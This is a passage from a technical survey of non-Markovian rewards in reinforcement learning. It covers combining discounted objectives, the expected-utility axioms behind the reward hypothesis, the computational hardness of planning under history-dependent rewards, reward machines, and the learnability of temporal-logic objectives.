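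| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent re-evaluates its plans every day, it gets the same four totals each time and plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

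Pitis shows that this problem is general. If there are at least three policies to choose from, none of them a mixture of the other two, no Markovian combination of objectives satisfies all of the following conditions. Each objective and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent, which means that today's ranking of tomorrow's options agrees with tomorrow's ranking. The combination is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the objectives are. Every objective affects the combination, and the rule for combining them works for any objectives.

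The proof starts from the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that the combined value must be a weighted sum w_1V_1 + w_2V_2 with fixed weights. Let D_1 and D_2 be the differences, under the two objectives, between tomorrow's values of two plans that begin with the same action. The difference between the plans' combined values today is then w_1γ_1D_1 + w_2γ_2D_2. If the combination has its own discount γ, this difference must also equal γ(w_1D_1 + w_2D_2). When the plans differ in value only under the first objective, D_2 = 0, so γ_1 = γ. Likewise, plans that differ only under the second objective give γ_2 = γ, so the two objectives must have equal discounts.

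Pitis fixes this by letting the weights change with the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9, so a day of play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent therefore works, as planned. It only needs to store one extra number per objective instead of its whole history.

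In this example, it is enough to let the reward depend on the step number. After h − 1 days, the weights are 0.5^(h−1) and 0.9^(h−1), whatever the agent did on those days, so the reward on day h can be 0.5 × 0.5^(h−1) for play and 0.3 × 0.9^(h−1) for work. This reward is additive, and backward induction handles it easily over a finite horizon. The weights depend on the agent's route only if the discounts vary with states or actions, which Pitis also allows. The impossibility theorem therefore rules out Markovian rewards that ignore the step number, but it does not show that combined objectives are hard to plan for.

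Pitis acknowledges that dynamic consistency also has a drawback, since the first day's preferences govern all later days. As a compromise, Pitis proposes mixing some of the current preferences into the weights at every step. In one calculation, the agent's preference shifts over ten days from playing daily to playing every tenth day. An agent bound entirely by its first-day preferences plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by those preferences. With a retention factor of 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same preferences, only 3% less.

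Preferences can be dynamically consistent without being Markovian. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the decision maker always agrees with their future self and the values follow a recursion, but the attitudes to time and risk in that recursion may depend on the full history.

### Beyond trajectory-wise rewards

A trajectory-wise reward ranks lotteries by an average, so it cannot express a ranking that breaks one of the first four axioms. Some common ways of dealing with risk break independence. Conditional value at risk, a measure used in finance, averages only a chosen share of the outcomes, starting from the worst. If that share is half, a guaranteed 4 scores 4, and an even chance of 0 or 10 scores 0. Now suppose either option is replaced with a guaranteed 10 if a fair coin lands heads. The first option becomes an even chance of 4 or 10,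 and its worst half still averages 4. The second becomes a 25% chance of 0 and a 75% chance of 10. Its worst half is equal parts 0 and 10, which averages 5, so the ranking reverses.

Limits on averages have the same effect. Suppose a courier wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 5 litres of fuel on average. A route with 1 parcel and 5 litres is then better than one with 3 parcels and 7 litres, because the second breaks the limit. Mixing each equally with a route that delivers 1 parcel on 3 litres gives averages of 1 parcel and 4 litres for the first mixture, and 2 parcels and 5 litres for the second. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the second is better. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and another in which continuity fails.

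Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what came first, so the total is always 1. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state solves it. A larger state does solve it for the best policy, but the full ranking also breaks independence. With a penalty of 4 times the variance, a guaranteed 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed 0 scores 0, but an even chance of either scores 1/2 − 4 × 1/4 = −1/2. No trajectory-wise reward can rank a gamble below both of its possible outcomes. By contrast, averaging the square root of each episode's total satisfies all four axioms.

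For objectives about variety, it matters whether we average over runs before or after measuring the variety. State entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over the states. Suppose an agent tosses a coin, enters one of two rooms and stays there. Over many runs, it spends half its time in each room, so the entropy of its average visits is 1 bit, the maximum. A policy of always choosing the left room scores 0, as does always choosing the right. The coin-tossing policy is a mixture of these two but scores higher than either, which violates independence, as the coin-flipping food deliveries did in the previous section.

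If the objective is instead the entropy within each run, averaged over runs, the coin-tossing policy scores 0 because each run stays in one room. This entropy depends on the whole trajectory, so a trajectory-wise reward can express it, but an additive one cannot. For an agent that spends two steps in the rooms, it equals the XOR reward, which is 1 if the rooms differ and 0 if they are the same. The entropy of the average visits belongs to convex reinforcement learning, which Mutti and colleagues, among others, have studied. Subramani and colleagues classify the objectives of convex reinforcement learning as functions of the expected visit counts ρ_π.

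Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, determining for each of the 289 ordered pairs whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. Trajectory-wise rewards can express everything that Markovian rewards, long-run average rewards, reward machines and temporal logic formulas can. Functions of the whole probability distribution over trajectories can express still more, including thresholds on probabilities. Trajectory-wise rewards also cannot express a bonus for choosing actions at random, because a trajectory records which action the agent took but not how likely the policy was to take it. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominant in expressive power and straightforward to optimise.

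Their map covers only policies without memory, and parts of it change when policies can use the history. Suppose one policy tosses a single coin and repeats the result for the whole bit string, while another tosses a new coin for every bit. Both have the same expected visit counts, so any function of those counts assigns them the same value. Only the second can produce a string containing both 0 and 1, which a reward machine can easily reward.

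The other two axioms that practical goals may break are continuity and completeness. The previous section's strict priority for safety, under which any risk of an accident outweighs speed, breaks continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues base their ordered reward components on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that expected utility still works without continuity if utilities have ordered components. If there is one infinitely bad outcome and the safe outcomes satisfy continuity, two components are enough.

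Completeness fails if two things are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If an apple and a banana are equally good, a slightly better apple beats the banana. But someone who cannot say whether a career in music is better than one in law may still be unable to if the musician's salary rises slightly. Numbers cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on such cases and give happiness and justice as possible examples.

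### What is left of the reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is almost trivially true if a goal is just a way of behaving. For any deterministic policy, even one that uses the whole history, we can define R(τ) to be 1 if every action in τ is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The policy always earns 1, so it is optimal. No deterministic behaviour, even walking into a wall until the episode ends, could therefore refute the claim that an agent is maximising some history-based reward. If the policy depends only on the state, a Markovian reward is enough, as in the previous section.

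Such a reward is useless to a designer, who would need to know the right policy before writing the reward down. Bowling and colleagues object that if a goal is just a policy, an agent with a goal has little left to work out. So they rank histories without reference to any environment, and the agent has to discover which policy leads to good histories in its own environment.

With goals defined this way, the hypothesis is a substantive claim, but for history-based rewards it is mostly a claim about preferences between lotteries over trajectories. For any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many trajectories, some R(τ) gives the same order. Independence and continuity restrict only how the ranking extends to lotteries, so whether history-based rewards are enough depends mainly on whether a reasonable goal can violate these two axioms.

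Defenders of the independence axiom can argue that reasonable preferences cannot violate it. If two options differ only in what happens when a coin lands heads, it seems odd to let the tails outcome decide between them. Psychologists have documented many violations, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is a separate matter from how they would state their goals. Subramani and colleagues catalogue many goals that trajectory-wise rewards cannot express, but wonder whether there is much to gain from expressing them if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity.

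Critics dispute that these violations are mistakes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so holding both preferences violates independence. But the 1% chance of nothing feels worse when the alternative was certain wealth. Pitis similarly doubts that preferences over trajectories must satisfy independence, because people often judge what happened by what else could have happened. A defender of independence could include the missed alternative in the description of the outcome, but then the reward would have to depend on more than the trajectory.

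The dispute about the fifth axiom is easier to settle, because wanting two different bits, or a full circuit in either direction, is not irrational in any ordinary sense. A defender of Markovian rewards therefore has to enlarge the state rather than appeal to rationality. Abel and Ho observe that the history of rewards has been shaped less by what they can express than by their computational advantages, especially that Markovian rewards work with dynamic programming.

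## Why planning becomes intractable

Backward induction stores one number for each state and step: the most that the agent can still earn from there. Under a non-Markovian reward, this number may depend on how the agent reached that state. The recursion still works if it runs over histories instead of states, but there are far more histories than states.

### The history tree

Let g be a history that ends in state s at step h, just before the agent acts, and let V(g) be the best expected value of R(τ) once g has happened. At the last step, V(g) is the largest R(τ) that any final action gives. Before that,

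V(g) = max over a of Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V(g, a, s′)

where (g, a, s′) is the history g followed by action a and next state s′. This is a Bellman equation, which means that it defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow. Unlike the version for ordinary MDPs, it has no term for the immediate reward, because the whole of R(τ) arrives at the end.

The histories form a tree in which each history branches into one longer history for every combination of action and next state. With a Markovian reward, all histories that end in the same state at the same step have the same best continuation, so planning needs only a table of S·H values, which is 200 values for the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. With a non-Markovian reward, their best continuations can differ, so the recursion may have to visit all (S·A)^H trajectories. For the same problem,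 this is 40^20, or about 10^32, compared with 8,000 operations for a Markovian reward. At a billion trajectories per second, a computer would need about 250,000 times the age of the universe.

Bacchus and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that dynamic programming on the original states is no longer available when rewards are non-Markovian, so one would nominally have to optimise over policies that map histories to actions, which would take a great deal of computation.

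A huge tree does not prove that planning is hard. Backward induction finds the best of 10^120 policies without trying them all, and some other algorithm might similarly avoid most of the history tree. To argue that no such algorithm exists, researchers usually show that it would also solve a problem already believed to be hard.

### Planning solves satisfiability

That problem is satisfiability, or SAT. Take variables that can be 1 (true) or 0 (false). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes the formula true. For example, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

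(x_1 ∨ x_2) ∧ (x_2 ∨ x_3) ∧ (¬x_2 ∨ ¬x_3)

The last two clauses together require x_2 and x_3 to differ, which leaves 001, 010, 101 and 110. The first clause then excludes 001.

Suppose an agent in the bit-string process chooses x_1, x_2 and x_3 in order, and R is 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. Backward induction over states fails at the last step, because there is only one state and it must assign that state a single best action. But the last bit should be 1 after 10 and 0 after 11, and after 00 neither bit makes the formula true.

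Any formula with H variables gives a planning problem with H steps in this way. Writing down the problem takes no longer than copying the formula, and neither does computing R for a given string. The best reward is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise, so a planner that always found the optimum in polynomial time would solve SAT in polynomial time. SAT is NP-hard even with three literals per clause, so planning is NP-hard too, even though the process has one state, two actions and no randomness.

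Allowing approximate answers does not make planning easier. A planner guaranteed to earn even a millionth of the best reward would have to return a satisfying string whenever one exists, because every other string earns 0.

Partial credit makes approximation possible. Suppose R is the fraction of clauses that the string satisfies, and each clause has three literals on different variables. A random string violates each clause with probability 1/8, so its average reward is 7/8. *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, cites a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 112/113 of the maximum unless P = NP. Johan Håstad later proved that, under the same assumption, no such algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum.

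*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) contains a related proof for an ordinary MDP with a Markovian reward. A sequence of binary actions again encodes truth values, and the expected reward depends on the fraction of clauses those values satisfy. Planning is NP-complete because the agent must choose the whole sequence without seeing the states along the way. Planning can therefore be hard even with a Markovian reward if the agent cannot respond to the current state.

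### Small policies can be hard to find

Prajapat and colleagues' result that memory doesn't help in a deterministic process with a fixed starting state is easy to prove. A policy can reproduce the trajectory with the highest reward by playing that trajectory's actions in order. A more elaborate policy can at most randomise between trajectories, and the average of their rewards cannot exceed the highest one.

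A Markovian policy can depend on the step number, so the bit-string process has 2^H deterministic Markovian policies. Each is easy to store and evaluate, but finding the best one is as hard as SAT.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that, with Markovian rewards, many processors working in parallel can solve deterministic processes very fast, which is probably impossible for stochastic ones. Deterministic processes lose this advantage when the reward is non-Markovian.

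Restricting the search to Markovian policies doesn't make planning easy in random processes either, because deterministic processes are a special case of random ones. The restriction may also reduce the reward the agent can earn, as it did in the corridor where the agent had to name the colour of the first room.

### Adding coin flips

Randomness makes planning harder still, even with only two states. Suppose a fair coin decides after each action whether the process moves to state 0 or state 1. The actions do not affect the states, so under an additive reward the agent can take the action with the highest immediate reward each time. But a trajectory alternates between actions and coin flips, and R can depend on both through a formula.

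Take the same formula as before, but let the agent choose only x_1 and x_3, and let the coin choose x_2 in between. The history tree has eight leaves, and the recursion gives:

| First action x_1 | Coin x_2 | Best reply x_3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none works | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Playing 0 first is worth 1/2 on average and playing 1 first is worth 1, so the optimal value is 1. An agent that fixed both actions in advance could get no more than 1/2, because x_3 has to differ from a coin flip that has not happened yet. Here the agent only needs to look at the current state before choosing x_3, but in a longer formula the last choice may have to match a flip from any earlier step.

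Christos Papadimitriou introduced this problem, now called stochastic satisfiability, in the 1980s. *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability* (Littman, 1999) describes it as deciding whether there is a value for x_1 such that, for a random x_2, there is a value for x_3, and so on, that makes the formula true with at least a given probability. To compute the highest achievable probability, one takes a maximum at each variable the player chooses and an average at each random variable, which is the same recursion as on the history tree.

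Stochastic satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which means it is in PSPACE and is PSPACE-hard. It is in PSPACE because a computer can explore the tree one branch at a time and reuse the memory. With 100 steps the tree has 2^199 leaves, but the computer only needs to store the current branch and one or two intermediate results for each level.

Papadimitriou's *Games against nature* (1985) replaces the hostile opponent in a game with one who moves at random. Several natural problems of this kind are still PSPACE-complete, which is more surprising than the hardness of games against a hostile opponent, because the random one isn't trying to win. A proof that the player can succeed often enough would be a whole policy, with a reply to every sequence of random moves.

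Approximation is no easier than in the deterministic case. Condon and colleagues build on a theorem about games in which Merlin, a player with unlimited computing power, exchanges messages with Arthur, who only flips coins. A referee then reads the exchange and accepts or rejects in polynomial time. The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has such a game. If the answer to the problem is yes, Merlin can make the referee accept with certainty. If the answer is no, the referee accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever Merlin does.

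This is a planning problem with a trajectory-wise reward, where Merlin's messages are the actions, Arthur's coin flips are the states, and R is 1 if the referee accepts. The optimal expected reward is 1 when the answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no. Suppose a fast planner always returned a policy that was quick to run and earned at least half the optimum. Simulating that policy a few hundred times would show whether it succeeds at least half the time or at most a third of the time, which would decide any problem in PSPACE with high confidence.

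Condon and colleagues showed that even estimating the expected number of satisfied clauses to within some constant factor is PSPACE-hard. So is estimating the chance of winning a generalised solitaire Mah-Jongg, in which the player removes matching pairs of tiles and uncovers hidden ones at random.

By contrast, sampling makes it easy to estimate the value of one fixed policy if the policy and the reward are quick to compute. If R is 0 or 1, the average over 10,000 simulated episodes is usually within 0.01 of the true value. Computing the value exactly is much harder. For a policy that plays random bits in the bit-string process, the value is the share of all 2^H strings that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly means counting the satisfying strings.

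### Policies too large to write down

A deterministic history-dependent policy must specify an action for every sequence of states that may occur. It doesn't need separate entries for past actions, since the policy and the earlier states determine them. Even so, with 10 states there can be 10^20 sequences at step 20 alone.

A policy with an enormous table may still have a short description, such as "always play 1". *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) gives a more useful example. Its rewards are Markovian, but the agent must keep its expected future cost below a limit after every history. In one case, the process starts in either of two states and then moves to a third, where an action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. That cost is within the limit for only one of the starting states, so the agent has to remember where it started.

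Gan and Mandal's algorithm stores only the reward and cost the agent should expect from now on, and computes the next action from these two numbers instead of writing out the whole policy. It finds a nearly optimal history-dependent policy in polynomial time, with small violations of the cost limits. Finding a nearly optimal policy that depends only on the state is NP-hard. The size of a policy therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to compute, and even an optimal string of only H bits can be hard to find.

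Some optimal policies probably have no short description of any kind. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) constructs a decision process that works like a betting game. The process first draws random literals until they form a formula with n variables. The agent then bets on whether the formula is satisfiable, after which the process draws random values for the variables. Betting "unsatisfiable" always earns a reward of 2. Betting "satisfiable" earns 2^(n+1) if the random values satisfy the formula and 1 otherwise.

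Suppose n = 3 and exactly one of the eight choices of values satisfies the formula. Betting "satisfiable" then gives a reward of 16 with probability 1/8 and 1 with probability 7/8. The average is 2.875, which is more than the 2 from betting "unsatisfiable". If no choice satisfies the formula, betting "satisfiable" gives only 1. The best bet is always the true answer, so an optimal policy has to solve SAT for every formula that may come up.

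Liberatore stored the growing formula in the state, which kept the reward Markovian but made the number of states exponential. With a trajectory-wise reward, the state only needs to show the latest draw, because R can depend on the earlier draws. In either version, a short and fast program for the optimal policy would also solve SAT with n variables. If such programs existed for every n, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that this sequence of ever larger complexity classes built on NP would stop growing at some level. Most complexity theorists believe that it never does.

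Liberatore also explains why the condition on this result would be difficult to remove. If P = PSPACE, every problem of this kind has an optimal history-dependent policy with a short description. An unconditional proof that some problems have no such policy would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ, a famous open problem.

### Searching for a hidden string

Another lower bound holds whether or not P equals NP. Suppose the planner cannot read the definition of R and can only try strings and observe their rewards. If one hidden string earns 1 and the other 2^H − 1 earn 0, finding the rewarded string can require a number of tries exponential in H.

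The planner can use earlier results to choose what to try next, but until it succeeds, every result is 0 and rules out only the string just tried. If the hidden string is equally likely to be any of the 2^H strings, k trials find it with probability at most k/2^H. A 50% chance of success therefore takes 2^(H−1) trials, which is 524,288 for H = 20. For H = 50, it would take almost 18 years at a million trials per second. No search strategy or extra computation between trials can reduce the number of trials needed.

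If the reward is additive, the planner can learn it in only H + 1 trials. It tries the all-zero string and then each of the H strings with a single 1. Subtracting the all-zero string's reward from each of the others gives the value of each bit, so for H = 20 the planner knows the reward of every string after 21 trials.

Policy gradient methods also have to search for the hidden string. The score-function formula multiplies each update by R(τ), which is zero for every other string, so an agent that plays random bits learns nothing until it happens to play the hidden string.

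The hidden string is an extreme case because a string with one wrong bit gets the same reward as a string with every bit wrong. If the reward were the number of bits that match the hidden string, it would be additive, and 21 trials would again be enough.

The hidden-string argument also requires that the planner cannot see the reward's definition. A planner given the formula ¬x_1 ∧ x_2 ∧ x_3 ∧ ¬x_4, for example, can read from it that the only rewarded string is 0110. The argument therefore applies only to agents that learn about the reward by trying things out. The SAT argument covers planners that have the formula, but it assumes that P and NP are different, which the hidden-string argument does not need.

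### How the reward is written down

As the first section noted, planning in the bit-string process is formally easy if R comes as a full table. The same is true in a random process, where the planner works backwards through a history tree with about as many branches as the table has entries. This is consistent with NP-hardness because the table is exponentially longer than the formula it replaces.

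Liberatore illustrates the effect with ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence is enough to describe this process, but a full listing needs 2^10 states and a probability for every action and pair of states, about 10 million numbers. Liberatore argues that planning with such listings looks easier only because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, and the listing makes the input much longer.

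Adding the whole history to the state has the same problem. Backward induction then takes polynomial time in the number of enlarged states, but that number is exponential in H, while the description of the original problem may be short. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, covers planning problems whose states are combinations of true-or-false variables. For problems described this compactly, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is PSPACE-complete for polynomial horizons, even though the goal depends only on the current state. Planning with a non-Markovian reward on two states can be just as hard, since the reward's short formula is in effect a compact description of an enormous MDP. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, found that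 the difficulty varies greatly with the representation and the type of policy.

Most rewards have no short formula. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the 20-bit strings, and descriptions of up to 1,000 bits can distinguish fewer than 2^1001 of them. Almost every reward therefore needs a description about as long as its table, which nobody can write down for a long horizon. The rewards that people use come from a formula, a program or a neural network, and the hardness results apply to those.

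### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The hardness results concern the worst case, so many individual formulas can still be easy. *Satisfiability solvers* (Gomes, Kautz and colleagues, 2007) reports that SAT solvers had become general-purpose tools for hardware and software verification, planning, and scheduling, even though every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

The difficulty of solving a random formula depends on its number of clauses per variable. Almost every formula is satisfiable when this ratio is low, and a solver quickly finds a solution; when it is high, almost none is satisfiable, and the solver often finds a contradiction quickly. Littman puts the hard region for three-literal clauses at around 4.2 clauses per variable, where about half of the formulas are satisfiable.

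Littman then ran a solver on 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables, varying the number of clauses and which variables were choices or coin flips. All versions became harder and then easier as clauses were added. The hardest version had only coin flips, although it belongs to a lower complexity class than the version that alternates between choices and flips. The solver can skip the second option at a choice if the first already reaches the required probability, but at a coin flip it usually has to examine both outcomes. The complexity class of a planning problem is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical small instance will take to solve.

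Restricting the reward is a more dependable way to make planning easy. If a small automaton can track everything in the past that affects the reward, as when the reward depends on whether the number of 1s is even, backward induction works again. But planning can still be hard when the reward looks simple. Prajapat and colleagues proved that rewards with diminishing returns can be hard to maximize, even approximately, in deterministic processes, and *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that exact planning is hard when only the best of k attempts counts.

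## Rewards that need only a finite memory

Planning for an even number of 1s is easy because the agent only has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd. The same approach works whenever histories can be sorted into a manageable number of groups so that the same continuation earns the same reward after any history in a group. A finite automaton tracks the current group, and the planner treats each pair of environment state and automaton state as one state of an ordinary MDP.

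### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the automaton formally. A reward machine has a finite set U of machine states, one of which is the starting state u_0, and it may have terminal states that end the episode. A labelling function L(s, a, s′) lists the events that occur when action a takes the environment from s to s′, such as "the agent has reached the office". Two rules then give the next machine state and the reward:

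u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′))

r = δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′))

This is the simple version. In the general one, each machine state has its own Markovian reward function r(s, a, s′).

Suppose a robot on a grid of 5 × 5 cells should fetch coffee from the top left corner and then deliver it to an office in the top right corner. Three machine states are enough:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
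|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot enters the coffee cell | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Robot enters the office | Delivered | 1 |
| Any | Anything else | Unchanged | 0 |

This reward is non-Markovian on the grid alone, because entering the office sometimes earns 1 and sometimes nothing. It becomes Markovian when each state is one of the 25 × 3 = 75 pairs of cell and machine state. Consider the middle cell of the top row with five steps left, and suppose every move succeeds. A robot carrying coffee is two steps from the office, so its value is 1. A robot without coffee needs two steps to reach the coffee and four more to reach the office, so its value is 0. Backward induction can compute both values on the 75 pairs, but on the 25 cells it would have to give both robots the same value.

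Tracking the machine's state adds little computation. With 4 actions and 20 steps, planning on the grid alone takes 25 × 4 × 25 × 20 = 50,000 operations. The machine's next state follows from its current state and the robot's move, so each pair still has at most 25 successors, and the enlarged problem takes 150,000 operations. The history tree, by contrast, has (25 × 4)^20 = 10^40 trajectories.

The solution is also exact. Since the machine is deterministic, every history of the robot corresponds to exactly one history of pairs, with the same probability and the same rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that any policy on the pairs has the same expected return in both problems, so an optimal policy on the pairs is also optimal for the original task.

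A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express a non-Markovian reward that depends only on which of finitely many regular expressions (patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition) the history matches. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that no reward machine can count the visits to a state, because an unlimited count needs unlimited memory. Over H steps, however, the count cannot exceed H, so H + 1 machine states can store it. With a finite horizon, the machine can at worst store the whole history, so the question is how many states it needs.

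### Errands in any order

Suppose the robot has k errands and R is 1 if it has finished all of them by the end of the episode. If the robot has to run them in a fixed order, the machine needs only k + 1 states, because it counts the finished errands. If any order will do, the machine has to track which errands are finished, so it needs 2^k states, one for each possible set.

No smaller machine would work. For any two different sets of finished errands, at least one errand, say posting a letter, is in only one of the sets. Suppose the robot then runs exactly the errands missing from the set that includes the letter. If it started from that set, it has now finished everything, but if it started from the other, the letter is still unposted. The same continuation leads to different rewards, so the machine needs a different state for each set.

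Ten errands on the grid give 25 × 1,024 = 25,600 pairs, compared with 275 for a fixed order, and 20 errands give about 26 million. A much better general method is unlikely, because deciding whether the robot can finish all its errands in H steps on an arbitrary map is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

### From formulas to machines

Research on such rewards started with logic. In 1996 Bacchus and colleagues wrote each reward as a formula paired with a number, which the agent receives whenever its history makes the formula true. They used past linear temporal logic, which adds the operators "previously" and "since" to ordinary logic. Thiébaux and colleagues list some of the goals this logic can express, such as rewarding something at most once every k steps, or only within k steps of a request.

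A finite memory can track these formulas because it can summarise the past one step at a time. "Somebody has asked for coffee at some point" is true now if somebody is asking now or if it was already true one step ago. One bit is enough to track it, and a longer formula needs at most one bit for each of its parts. But m bits have 2^m combinations, and some formulas need a separate memory state for each. Rewarding the robot for visiting the kitchen at most once every ten steps takes only 11 memory states, because the memory just has to store how long ago the last visit was. Rewarding it for being in the kitchen if it was in the office exactly ten steps ago takes 1,024 states, because the memory must record whether the robot was in the office at each of the last ten steps.

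The logic also cannot express some rewards that automata can. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that it cannot reward a property for holding over an even number of consecutive steps. For the same reason, no single formula can identify bit strings of any length that have an even number of 1s, although an automaton with two states can.

Bacchus and colleagues developed two methods for translating a formula into an MDP. One produces the smallest possible MDP but requires a lot of preprocessing, while the other is fast but produces a larger MDP. Thiébaux and colleagues instead used formulas about the future and built the enlarged MDP while searching for a policy, so the planner creates only the states it reaches.

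*Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also starts from formulas about the future, interpreted over finite histories, and turns each one into an automaton. In the worst case, the size of the resulting MDP is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, roughly 2^(2^n), which exceeds four billion at n = 5. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton that may guess, and the other from making that automaton deterministic, which removes the guessing. For example, to check that the robot was in the office exactly ten steps before the end, an automaton that may guess needs 11 states, since it waits, guesses that the end is ten steps away, and counts down. A deterministic one has to store the last ten steps, which again takes 1,024 states.

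That is a worst case, and many useful formulas give small automata. In Camacho and colleagues' example, an assistive robot earns 100 for making sure a patient takes medication after lunch, and the automaton has three states. The description of the enlarged MDP grows only polynomially with the size of the automata, because it has one true-or-false variable per automaton state. The number of combinations of automaton states can still grow exponentially with the number of automata. Ten errands, each with a two-state automaton, need only 20 variables but produce 1,024 combinations.

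Even after an exact translation, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may find no reward to guide it. Camacho and colleagues therefore use reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress through the automaton. Each automaton state u gets a potential φ(u), and a move from u to u′ earns an extra γφ(u′) − φ(u). In the coffee example with no discounting, suppose φ is 0.5 while the robot is carrying coffee and 0 otherwise. Picking up the coffee then earns 0.5, and delivering it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A robot still holding the coffee at the end loses that 0.5. Every trajectory has the same total reward as before, so the best policy is unchanged, but some of the reward arrives earlier.

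They tested this on a planning problem in which a student must pass every course in an order that respects the prerequisites. With four years of four courses each, none of the five planners reached the goal in any of 30 runs without shaping. With shaping, all five reached it in all 30.

Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in 2018. They argued that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program from the agent. A designer can write the machine directly or translate it from a formula. An agent that has the machine can turn each real step into one experience for every machine state. If it enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but it can work out that the same step with coffee would have earned 1 and update its estimates for that case too.

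### Tasks without a deadline

Linear temporal logic was originally a logic of infinite sequences. Its formulas can express tasks such as "eventually reach the exit", "never enter the storeroom" or "keep returning to the charger forever". The agent tries to maximise the probability that its infinite trajectory satisfies the formula.

If the dynamics are known, a planner can again pair the environment with an automaton. Learning a policy when they are unknown is much harder. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin studied whether learning can have a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, meaning that after a bounded number of samples, the agent has a near-optimal policy with high probability, whatever the environment. They proved that this is possible exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number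 of steps always settles whether it is true. No such guarantee is possible for any other formula, even if the agent has a simulator and can try any action in any state.

Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms, and the door locks behind it. Each room has a lever. In one room, each pull opens an exit with a small probability p, and in the other the lever does nothing. The task is to get out eventually. An agent that keeps pulling the working lever gets out with probability 1, and an agent in the other room never does. The agent may first test both levers in a simulator. If p is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 pulls of each lever open nothing, and the agent has to guess. More pulls would help, but p could be smaller still, so no fixed number of pulls is enough for a guarantee that has to cover every p.

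A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has only 100 steps, the working lever gets it out with a probability of about 0.0001, so picking the wrong room barely lowers the agent's chance of escape. A known lower bound on p would also help. If a working lever opens the exit at least once in 100 pulls on average, 500 pulls without success leave less than a 1% chance that the lever works.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a more general condition. Roughly, learning is possible if, for any margin of error, one can compute a number of steps after which the rest of the trajectory changes the objective by less than that margin. Discounted rewards satisfy this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01 to the total.

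Many practical algorithms replace the formula with an objective that does have this property. They translate the formula into an automaton, attach rewards to it, and add parameters such as a discount factor. According to the same paper, which reviews these methods, the new objective has the same optimal policy as the formula only in a limit of the parameters that no actual run reaches. Suppose the agent with the two rooms has a third option, a hatch that lets it out immediately with probability 1% and otherwise traps it forever. If p is one in a million and the discount factor is 0.999, the working lever is worth only about 0.001, so the agent prefers the hatch, even though the lever is certain to work eventually. A discount factor of 0.99999 corrects the mistake, but it also fails if p is small enough.

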